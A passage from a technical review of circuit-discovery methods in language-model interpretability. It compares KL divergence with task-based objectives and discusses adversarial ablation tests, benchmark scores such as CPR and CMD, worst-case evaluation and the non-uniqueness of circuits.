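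Another commenter, who works on splitting models into parameter components, reported similar problems when pruning large graphs of components. They recommended ablating many random or adversarially chosen subsets of the components to be pruned, instead of ablating them all at once.

### Putting the deleted parts back

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this idea on "The princess lost", the prompt from the first section, for which their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They trained masks over the model's rank-one pieces in two ways, both scored by cross-entropy on that word.

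In the simpler version, the search deletes everything that the masks mark as unneeded and checks the probability of "her". It finds a circuit of six pieces, which form two readable paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely after it. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. Someone could easily conclude that the rest of the model is irrelevant to this prediction or even interferes with it.

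The adversarial test checks this conclusion by restoring some of the deleted pieces, which should do no harm if they are irrelevant. It uses gradient steps to choose how much of each piece to restore to make "her" as unlikely as possible. In the example at the start of this section, the test would restore the component that the task search deleted, and the probability of the right pronoun would fall from 0.953 to 0.5. With the six-piece circuit, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

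In the other version, the search had to keep the probability of "her" high despite the adversary and random restorations. The penalty on size was also less than a tenth as large. The resulting circuit had 150 pieces and gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under adversarial masks. That is far above 0.0005 but below the original 0.586, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that even this circuit misses some of the relevant computation.

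| Circuit for "her" | All deleted pieces left out | Random restoration | Adversarial restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The random column shows that an adversary was necessary, because restoring pieces at random did not expose the problem with the six-piece circuit. A separate search that used only random restoration found 14 pieces, and their probability under adversarial masks was also below 0.0005. A similar prompt did not expose the problem either, because the six pieces also predicted "her" after "The lady lost", with probability 0.895.

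The six pieces correspond almost exactly to the most influential pieces on the two main paths of the larger circuit, so unlike Drori's nonsense circuit, they are a real part of the model's computation. They aren't enough to explain the output, though, because they don't include whatever stops other parts of the model from predicting other words.

A second example shows how this can lead to a wrong conclusion about a particular part. The model closes the bracket in "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing a set of first-stage attention pieces at the last position from the full model reduces this to 0.015, so the model depends on them. When the same kind of pieces are removed from the circuit found with adversarial masks, the probability is about 1.000 under the ordinary test, in which the deleted pieces stay out, so they would have seemed unnecessary. Under adversarial masks, it is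 0.021.

The adversary can restore pieces in strange proportions, creating states that the model never enters, and a circuit might then need extra pieces only to withstand those states. The commenter who recommended adversarial ablation warned that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group makes the adversary choose one scheme for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot adapt to the noise in each one. A batch offers less protection when the circuit is found on a single prompt, so some of the 150 pieces may have no role in the normal prediction.

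### The target, the ablation scheme and the prompts

Task loss made these failures possible, but so did the researchers' ablation method and their narrow set of prompts. Drori's searches combined all three, and Drori did not repeat the searches with KL, so we cannot tell from these results alone how much each contributed.

The result on the nonsense task depends on what the search minimizes. Suppose the original model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "when" 0.001, while the pruned model gives them 0.001 and 0.95. The KL divergence is then more than 6, so a search for low KL divergence would not select this circuit. The choice of objective also explains why the six-piece circuit is more confident than the model. Raising the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895 lowers the cross-entropy but gives a KL divergence of at least 0.32.

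Deletions can still cancel each other after the target changes. In the two-weight model from earlier, removing w₁ alone gives a KL of 0.46, but removing both weights gives only 0.11. A search that accepts any KL below 0.2 could therefore delete both weights as unimportant. An adversary would reveal the mistake by restoring w₂, which raises the KL to 0.46. The choice of replacement values matters for the same reason. Using zeros made it easier to fit the scrambled network of Conmy and colleagues and usually gave Drori smaller circuits, which suggests that zeros leave more combinations for a search to exploit.

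Bushnaq and colleagues used the same label to find the larger circuit as they had for the six-piece one, but they changed the ablation scheme and lowered the penalty on size. The larger circuit held up far better under adversarial masks, although the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. A search scored against the label can therefore find a much more robust circuit. However, scoring against the label still led to overconfidence. The larger circuit gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when all the deleted pieces are left out, so it is even more overconfident than the smaller one.

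Changing the target or the ablation scheme may not distinguish Drori's two gender rules. One circuit could follow the first person's gender and another the second person's. If both give the same probabilities on every opposite-gender prompt, they have the same KL and the same cross-entropy. KL could distinguish them only if the model's errors or uncertainty on those prompts fit one rule better. Adding prompts with two people of the same gender would distinguish them under either objective. KL makes varied prompts easier to add because it needs no labels, but the researcher still has to include same-gender ones.

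A circuit that describes the model correctly on a narrow set of prompts can still be misleading about what its components do on other inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input, and therefore tests whether individual weights have an explanation that holds across all the training data. For example, a neuron that detects quotation marks in one set of Python prompts may do something else in other code, and measuring KL or cross-entropy on the original prompts would not reveal this.

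## Experiments that compare the two objectives

Few researchers have run the same search twice and changed only the objective. Conmy and colleagues did so when they introduced ACDC, which works back from the output and tests one edge at a time. Their results favour KL divergence for ACDC, but much less clearly for the two other methods they tried.

### ACDC under each objective

Let G be the original model, H the subnetwork that remains at some point in the search, and H′ the same subnetwork without one more edge. ACDC deletes that edge for good if

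KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

where each KL is an average over the prompts and τ is the threshold. To search with a task metric instead, a researcher replaces both KL terms with that metric, with its sign set so that lower is better.

The rule compares each deletion with the current subnetwork, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. In the two-weight model, where w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 add up to a logit of 1 in favour of A, suppose τ is 0.2. If ACDC tests w₁ first, it keeps w₁, because deleting it would raise KL by 0.46, and then deletes w₂, which raises KL by only 0.08. If ACDC tests w₂ first, it deletes both weights, because deleting w₂ raises KL to 0.08 and then deleting w₁ raises it only to 0.11.

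The objective determines whether ACDC can keep w₂. If A is correct and the metric is the logit difference, deleting w₂ improves the score from 1 to 2, so ACDC deletes it at every threshold τ. If the metric is KL divergence, ACDC keeps w₂ when τ is below 0.083.

Conmy and colleagues saw the same pattern with the negative name movers, the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the correct name's logit. ACDC never found them when it used the logit difference, and with KL it found them only at very low thresholds. At a threshold of about 0.004, the KL search kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges to several heads that the hand-made circuit lacks. At 0.0575, it kept nine heads, all in the hand-made circuit but none of them negative name movers. A KL search that returns a circuit small enough to read can therefore miss the same heads as a search that uses the logit difference.

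### Recovering circuits that people found by hand

To compare the objectives more broadly, Conmy and colleagues checked how well each search recovered circuits from earlier research. They ran each search at many settings and recorded what share of the known circuit's edges it kept and what share of the other edges it kept. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. They drew the curve pessimistically between the settings they tried, so an area below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the search did worse than chance.

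The table gives these areas for ACDC, for mask training adapted from Cao and colleagues, and for gradient scores adapted from Michel and colleagues. All three methods took their replacement values from another input. The task metric is the logit difference for name completion and Python documentation. For the later-year task, it is the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid ones. Conmy and colleagues label these results "Loss", but none of the three tasks uses cross-entropy as its metric.

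| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Masks, KL | Masks, task metric | Gradients, KL | Gradients, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

ACDC does far better with KL on two tasks and about equally well with either objective on the third. Mask training does clearly better with KL only on name completion. The gradient scores do slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks, but it is unclear what the areas in their KL column reflect. Conmy and colleagues' formula for these scores uses the slope of the metric at the original model, where the slope of KL is zero, so every KL score should be zero apart from rounding errors.

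The size of the gap also depends on choices other than the objective. When Conmy and colleagues counted recovered components instead of edges, ACDC scored 0.880 on name completion with KL and 0.777 with the task metric, a much smaller gap than for edges. When they replaced deleted values with zeros, mask training on the later-year task scored 0.163 with KL and 0.639 with the task metric, whereas ACDC still did better with KL.

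Conmy and colleagues prefer KL partly because a search can push a task metric far above the original model's value. On name completion, some small subnetworks reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the original model. Trying to match the model's logit difference instead made ACDC unstable, as the second section described. They also tried keeping every edge whose deletion noticeably changed the logit difference in either direction. This rule should protect negative heads, but it was even worse at recovering the name-completion circuit than maximising the logit difference.

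### How far to trust the reference circuits

These comparisons assume that the hand-made circuits are correct, but Conmy and colleagues warn that they probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The researchers who made the circuits also used task metrics, so any bias in the circuits is more likely to favour the task objective. This makes ACDC's better results with KL more convincing.

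The Python documentation task shows that recovery can be a poor measure of behaviour. In this task, a small transformer has to continue a function's documentation with the right argument name. Conmy and colleagues measured several subnetworks with both kinds of score.

| Subnetwork | Edges | KL from original model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
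| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-made circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

On average, the hand-made circuit scores a wrong argument name above the correct one, and its output is far from the model's. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles it and has both faults. On this task, a search can therefore get a recovery score near 1 with a circuit that neither performs the task nor matches the model. The circuit from the logit-difference search is better on both measures, although it has nearly three times as many edges.

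A method with a low area under the curve can still produce a good result at one threshold. In their abstract, Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC found all five types of component in the later-year circuit, using 68 edges that earlier researchers had all identified by hand. That run used the task metric, yet ACDC with the task metric on this same task has the lowest area in the recovery table. The area covers every threshold they tried, whereas the 68 edges come from one that worked well. A researcher without a known circuit to check against could not tell which threshold that was.

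Conmy and colleagues also used KL to find subnetworks that continue repeated sequences, and then evaluated those subnetworks by task loss. The plots of score against size looked much the same as when they evaluated the subnetworks by KL. The equation in the second section predicts this for a task where the model's own predictions are mostly good.

### Two scores for circuits of every size

The second section introduced CPR and CMD, the two scores that Mueller and colleagues use in their benchmark, MIB. Both start from the average logit difference m between the correct answer and the answer that would be correct for the replacement input. For a circuit C, the original model N and a fully ablated model ∅, they define

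f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

They compute f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. If C(k) is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance are

CPR = ∫ f(C(k)) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C(k))| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD.

Suppose one method's circuits have an f of 0 with no edges, 1 with 10% of the edges, 2 with 50% and 1 with all of them. With straight lines between these points, CPR is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.40, and CMD is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.50. Another method also reaches 1 at 10% but stays there, so its CPR is 0.95 and its CMD is 0.05. The first method scores better on CPR and worse on CMD because its circuits outperform the model. If no curve goes above 1, CMD is 1 − CPR, so the two scores rank methods identically.

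Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because circuits that keep more than half of the edges make up half of the range of k, while those that keep 5% or less make up only a twentieth. For name completion in GPT-2 Small, random circuits score 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, the same as a curve that stays at 0 up to half of the edges and then rises linearly to 1. A method could therefore do well on either score with circuits too large for anyone to interpret, even if its small circuits were poor.

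In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same rescaled logit difference to study how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They call a circuit perfect if it scores 1, which matches the original model, but they also look for methods that reach the highest score with the fewest components. These goals agree only while the score is below 1, because above 1 a higher score is a worse match. In a second test, they ablate the circuit and keep everything else, which should bring the score down to 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, so here the researchers did not have to choose between scoring high and matching the model.

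### How methods rank on CPR and CMD

The benchmark applies both scores to the same methods. The table shows results for two small models on name completion and for one of them on questions about an object's colour. EAP and EAP-IG, the gradient-based methods from the third section, score edges by their effect on the logit difference, as does the exact search that patches one edge at a time. The mask method, from Li and Janson, trains a mask to preserve the original model's behaviour.

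| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small: CPR | CMD | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR | CMD | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| One edge at a time | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Trained mask | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 |

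On name completion, the trained mask is about as good as EAP-IG on CMD and much worse on CPR. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the mask is trained to preserve the model's behaviour, not to find components that help with the task. A CPR just below 1 is the best that a circuit can do without outperforming the model. On the colour questions, however, the mask's CPR of 1.17 means that some of its circuits outperformed the model, so training to match the model did not keep the logit difference close to the model's at every circuit size. That dataset is small, with 110 training questions and 50 in each test set, so the mask may have overfitted.

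The comparison with EAP-IG changes both the method and the objective. A cleaner comparison is possible within EAP-IG, because the same edge scores can produce either kind of circuit. Circuits for CPR take the edges with the highest signed scores, while circuits for CMD take those with the largest absolute scores. On name completion in Gemma-2 2B, the signed circuits have a CPR of 3.20, so their rescaled logit difference, averaged over all sizes, is more than three times the model's. The absolute circuits have a CMD of 0.04, so they stay very close to the model.

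Comparing the two scores also shows what kind of errors a method makes. On name completion in Qwen, EAP is no better than random on CPR but far better than random on CMD, probably because it identifies the important edges but often gets the signs of their effects wrong.

Neither score measures whether a circuit contains the right edges, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit for name completion. A version of EAP-IG that blends internal values instead of input embeddings recovered the circuit's edges best, with an area of 0.81. The trained mask scored 0.74 and ordinary EAP-IG 0.71. The exact one-edge search scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random circuits, although it had the best CMD for GPT-2 Small among the methods in the table. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact search on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain its low score. They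 also note that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

CMD is a narrower test of matching than KL because it compares only an average logit difference, not the full output distribution. The benchmark therefore does not show which method best reproduces a model's full output. It also provides little evidence about models that are usually wrong, because the researchers focus on model-task combinations with at least 75% accuracy.

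### An objection to CMD

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) object in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that CMD can penalise a method for accurate scores. If a method correctly gives a harmful component a large negative score, ranking by absolute value adds that component to the circuit early. The circuit's f then falls well below 1, and CMD rises.

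For example, suppose three components add +2, +2 and −3 to the logit difference, for a total of 1. A method that measures them exactly adds the −3 first and then each +2, so its circuits have logit differences of −3, −1 and 1, at distances of 4, 2 and 0 from the model. A less accurate method measures the −3 as −1 and adds it last. Its circuits have logit differences of 2, 4 and 1, at distances of 1, 3 and 0, so it gets the better CMD.

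The problem is how the researcher builds circuits from the scores. Someone with the exact scores could add a +2 first, then the −3, then the other +2, for logit differences of 2, −1 and 1. The distances would be 1, 2 and 0, which is better than either of the other orders. CMD correctly assigns a large distance to a circuit containing only the −3, since that circuit behaves nothing like the model. But CMD is an unfair test of the scores themselves when the researcher always adds the components with the largest scores first.

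Edin and colleagues developed GIM, a method that changes how gradients flow backwards through a transformer. One reason for the change is that attention can compensate for a small change at one position by giving more weight to another position with similar information, so ordinary gradients understate how much both matter. Over eleven combinations of model and task, GIM has an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. On CMD the two methods are about equal. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive from negative effects, a distinction that CMD removes by taking absolute values. GIM is therefore a large improvement for finding circuits that perform a task, but the benchmark gives little sign that its circuits match the model any better than EAP-IG's.

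### The 2025 shared task

In a competition based on the same benchmark, researchers could optimise for either score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit-finding methods from three teams.

Nikankin's team worked on how to choose edges once the scores are known. They recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also filled a fixed share of each circuit with the most positive edges and the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores. In the three-component example, a two-component circuit split equally between these two rules would contain a +2 and the −3, which is the better choice. Their entry did especially well on CMD, scoring 0.02 for name completion in GPT-2 Small and 0.01 in Qwen.

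Mondorf's team averaged the edge scores of several methods, including three versions of EAP and a mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. This combination had the highest CPR, at 2.43 for GPT-2 Small and 1.88 for Qwen on name completion. Its CMD was also good, at 0.03 and 0.02. A method can therefore do well on both scores if it uses a different rule to select the circuits for each.

A method can still beat another on CPR but do much worse on CMD. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the entry from Nikankin's team had a better CPR than plain EAP (1.22 against 1.00) but a worse CMD (0.45 against 0.09). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. Many results are missing because teams submitted circuits for only some of the models, and the report does not compare running times.

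### Swapping layers between models

Research on model compression offers a comparison on ordinary text, where cross-entropy is the natural task objective. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* starts with a small student model that learned to imitate a larger teacher, and swaps the teacher's layers back in one at a time. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, students of BERT and GPT-2, have six layers each, so there are only 64 combinations of swapped layers and 720 orders for swapping them, few enough to test them all.

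Across these combinations, KL to the teacher and perplexity on Wikipedia text had a correlation of 0.981 for DistilBERT and 0.955 for DistilGPT2. The paper also proves a bound on how far the two can diverge. KL to the teacher ranks models the same way as perplexity on text the teacher generates. If every intermediate model's log-perplexity on real text is within η of its log-perplexity on the teacher's text, then the average log-perplexity over a sequence of swaps also differs by at most η. Two swap orders whose averages are more than 2η apart must therefore rank the same way on both kinds of text.

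When the teacher's distribution equals the true one, η is zero and the error term in the second section disappears. But BERT and GPT-2 are weak models by current standards, so excellent teachers alone can't explain the close agreement. The size of the changes probably matters more. Replacing whole layers changes the output a lot, so KL is large and the error term is small relative to it. The same correlation would be much less likely among thousands of minor edges, where the error term can be larger than KL.

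Although the two objectives were highly correlated over all the candidates, the same order was not always best on both. For DistilBERT, the order with the lowest KL along the way also had the lowest perplexity. For DistilGPT2, 32 of the 720 orders had lower perplexity than the order with the lowest KL.

With larger models, the researchers could test only 200 random orders and two simple ones, first layer to last and last to first. For two Qwen3 models, swapping from last to first gave the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text but not the highest accuracy across ten tasks, including science questions and reading comprehension. Low cross-entropy on general text is therefore not a reliable substitute for a task objective.

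Choosing the layer with the lowest KL at each step, measured on only 64 text samples, worked better. It beat all 200 random orders for Qwen3-4B and Pythia-6.9B, and all but one for Qwen3-8B. It failed on Llama-3.2-3B until the researchers forced it to swap the first layer first. So matching a capable teacher can be a practical way to preserve many abilities at once, even when the goal isn't to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

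### Equal accuracy, different answers

A compressed model, like a pruned circuit, can keep the original model's accuracy while failing on different questions. If both models are right on 80% of questions, there could be as many as 40% on which one is right and the other is wrong.

A low KL does limit such changes. Suppose the original model's top answer leads every other answer by at least d in probability. For another answer to overtake it, the probabilities must change by at least d in total. Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL to differences in probability, then implies that KL on that question is at least d²/2.

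In the example from the first section, a model gives 48 a probability of 0.7 and 38 a probability of 0.2, so d is 0.5. No ablation can change its answer unless KL reaches 0.125. If the average KL over 100 such questions is 0.01, the total is 1, and at most eight answers can have changed. The limit is much weaker when the top two probabilities are close. If the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a KL of about 0.0002 is enough to reverse their order. A compressed model with low KL can therefore still change many answers if the original's top two probabilities were often close.

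## Where matching the model falls short, and objectives that combine both

A low KL limits how many answers a subnetwork can change, which is a reason to prefer KL for explaining a model. KL also has weaknesses, and some researchers have responded by adding a task loss to it.

### Components unrelated to the behaviour

KL counts changes in the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model completing "John gave a drink to" gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49, "John" 0.01, "the" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.30. One component makes "the" more likely after "to", whatever the names are. Ablating it lowers "the" to 0.05 and raises all other tokens in proportion. Another component helps tell the two names apart. Ablating it lowers "Mary" to 0.44 and raises "John" to 0.06.

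| Ablated component | KL, full vocabulary | KL, two names only | Logit difference (originally 3.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "the" | 0.140 | 0 | 3.89 |
| Tells the names apart | 0.035 | 0.070 | 1.99 |

A search that accepts any deletion with a KL below 0.1 would keep the component for "the" and delete the one that tells the names apart, even though deleting it reduces the logit difference by almost half.

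The usual remedy, described in the second section, is to compute KL over only the candidate answers. This reverses the ranking here, but a subnetwork can then score perfectly while rarely producing either name. Taking the replacement values from a sentence that differs only in its names also helps. The component for "the" should have nearly the same value in both sentences, so ablating it changes little.

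Circuits found with a task objective aren't necessarily specific to that task either. Li and Subramani used the task form of EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons) lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, but much less consistent from prompt to prompt.

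### Averages that hide bad cases

Researchers usually average KL over prompts. Because KL is never negative, a low average limits how many prompts can have a high KL, but not how high the KL on those prompts can be. If the average is 0.59, for example, at most a tenth of prompts can have a KL of 5.9 or more.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. The adversarial masks described earlier vary which deleted parts return, whereas this test varies the prompts. For each task they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, which supplied the values for everything outside the circuit, and measured KL for all million pairs. They also ran a milder version with matched pairs, as in the original studies. For name completion, for instance, the two sentences then share the same place and object.

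| Circuit | Any pair: mean KL | Any pair: maximum | Matched pairs: mean KL | Matched pairs: 99th percentile | Matched pairs: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If a model is almost certain of an answer, a KL of 0.59 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.55, and a KL of 8.83 means a probability of about 0.00015.

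uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prefer the unrestricted pairs, on the grounds that the published explanation of the name-completion circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. The high averages may partly reflect the full-vocabulary problem, since a new object can shift the probabilities of many words besides the names. But the matched pairs also produced clear failures on ordinary sentences. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to someone after an outing with Stephen. The model's top answer is "Stephen", and the circuit's is "Jacob".

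The name-completion circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, possibly because parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. For the Python documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs used the same replacement prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it.

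A high KL was less worrying for the later-year circuit, because its top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst unrestricted pairs. These pairs combined a late starting year, such as 1694, with a replacement ending in 01. Few endings are valid after 94, while nearly all are valid after 01, so the two distributions are far apart.

Measuring the tail of the KL distribution takes relatively few prompts. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile KL is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. No such bound exists for the maximum, because the highest KL could always occur on a prompt that nobody sampled.

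*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that extreme scores on single prompts are often harmless. Its measure divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect, and the score is the distance of that ratio from 1. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, the score is 2. If the effects are 0.50 and 0.52, the score is 0.04, although the gap is the same. Small model effects explain many bad ratio scores, but they can't explain the KL results above, because KL has no such denominator.

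The same paper gives another reason to distrust averages. It finds a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, and these circuits fall into two groups based on how the sentences are worded, with almost no overlap between the groups. A circuit based on average scores may blend two mechanisms and describe neither well.

Recent methods aim for guarantees instead of averages. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires a circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the risk that the circuit would change if the researcher had collected slightly different examples.

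### When KL prefers the worse circuit

KL can also mislead researchers when they choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same search method. They scored each circuit by KL on one set of prompts and counted how often it gave the model's own answer (or, for the later-year task, a valid year) on another set. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on the second test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

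Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a near-tie can flip even when the KL is tiny. The losses averaged only one to two percentage points of agreement. Choosing by a task score instead made little difference. Over all the pairs, KL chose wrongly 18.0% of the time, the logit difference 16.4%, and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers 17.6%. The ablation method mattered more. When the researchers replaced missing values with zeros, KL's error rate rose to 41.2%.

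Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation gives the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive, and that some circuits are merely less disrupted by those inputs. They took 100 of the wrong choices and restored the model's original values on some of the connections outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the better KL score, including on held-out prompts. Because they tried up to 50 restorations per case, this shows that a suitable one nearly always existed, but not that a typical one would work. Still, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough in 60 cases.

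### Many subnetworks that match equally well

Even a perfect match to the original model may not identify a unique circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the same answer as the network on every test input.

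They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. On average, a circuit had about 536 assignments consistent with its neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

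Méloux and colleagues measured agreement on answers, which is a weaker requirement than zero KL. Requiring zero KL would presumably eliminate some of the 85 circuits, but it wouldn't help choose between explanations of the same circuit, because they all share the same output. A task objective wouldn't help either, because the network always answered correctly, and so did every circuit that matched it.

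They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that all these networks are far simpler than language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem persists in language models but may be less serious than it appears from the numbers. The study used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a sequence repeats and the model has to continue it as before. The task varied only in how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least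 99% of the circuits' performance.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search was selecting among interchangeable routes through a single mechanism. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur in most runs. But repeating the search with one method won't reveal that method's bias. Li and Subramani found that circuits from two scoring methods for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components (a Jaccard index of 0.23), while circuits from one method for two different tasks shared 56%.

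### Helpful and harmful components with the same score

KL is never negative, so it can't show whether a component is harmful. In the fourth section's example, ablating a negative head raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.49 to 0.60. Ablating a different head might lower it from 0.49 to 0.38. KL is 0.025 for both ablations, but cross-entropy falls by 0.20 for the first and rises by 0.25 for the second.

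Adding a task loss to KL lets a search treat these two heads differently. It doesn't solve the problems of averaging or non-uniqueness, because the task loss is also an average and many subnetworks can score equally well on both objectives.

### Two ways to add a task loss

Some recent methods still match the model without labels. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, minimise KL plus a penalty on how much information the circuit retains from the full model. Zheng, He and colleagues, in *S³martCirc*, combine KL with cross-entropy instead:

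L = α·KL(p‖q) − (1 − α)·log q(y)

Here p and q are as before, y is the correct answer, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the loss is pure KL, and at α = 0 it is pure cross-entropy. A further penalty keeps the circuit small. The method alternates between this search and a second step that sorts the selected components into those that transform information and those that pass it on.

On name completion in GPT-2, Zheng and colleagues tried five values of α. Performance was best at 0.75 and fell sharply at 1, where the loss has no cross-entropy term. They conclude that some components support the right answer without changing the output much. However, they measured performance by removing the circuit from the model and recording the drop in accuracy. Circuits made of components that help with the right answer score well on this test, so including some cross-entropy in the loss was likely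 to improve the results. The test also doesn't show whether the circuit would reproduce the model's output on its own.

Removing the method's circuit for name completion in GPT-2 lowered accuracy by 96%, compared with 71% for the best alternative, although the method's circuit was about twice as large. IBCircuit found a connected circuit in three of the six combinations of model and task, and removing it left accuracy unchanged each time. The two methods differ in much more than the task term, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of combining the two objectives.

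The best weight also seems to vary. Zheng and colleagues used 0.75 in four of the six combinations and 0.25 in the other two. For name completion, they used 0.75 in GPT-2 and Qwen 3 1.7B but 0.25 in Llama 3.2 1B.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* adds a margin loss to KL, along with a size penalty weighted by λ:

L = (1 − λ)·[KL(p‖q) + max(0, m − (z_right − z_wrong))] + λ·size

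The subnetwork's logits for the right and wrong answers are z_right and z_wrong. The margin loss is zero once z_right exceeds z_wrong by at least m, so unlike cross-entropy, it stops rewarding extra confidence. KL and the margin loss always have equal weight, and only λ varies across the experiments.

The paper reports KL, logit difference and accuracy separately for GPT-2 on name completion and on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

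| Method | Names: KL | Names: logit difference | Names: accuracy | Pronouns: KL | Pronouns: logit difference | Pronouns: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.447 | −0.18 | 0% | 0.148 | 2.56 | 90.3% |
| Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 3.62 | 95.2% | 0.070 | 3.98 | 98.8% |
| DiscoGP | 6.687 | 8.75 | 93.1% | 5.090 | 5.38 | 95.2% |
| Node pruning (KL and margin) | 0.466 | 5.01 | 95.8% | 0.337 | 4.74 | 98.4% |

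Node pruning was about as accurate as Edge Pruning but further from the original model on both tasks, probably partly because it removed more of the network. For name completion, it deleted half of the MLP blocks, while Edge Pruning kept them all. The margin loss may also have contributed. Earlier studies measured logit differences of 3.56 and 4.11 for the full model on their own name-completion prompts, so node pruning's 5.01 is probably too high. A separate node-pruning run reached 7.92.

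DiscoGP, which prunes both connections and individual weights, would rank first on both tasks by logit difference alone, but it also has by far the highest KL. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DiscoGP sets removed parts to zero and the other methods don't.

### Mixed objectives when the model is wrong

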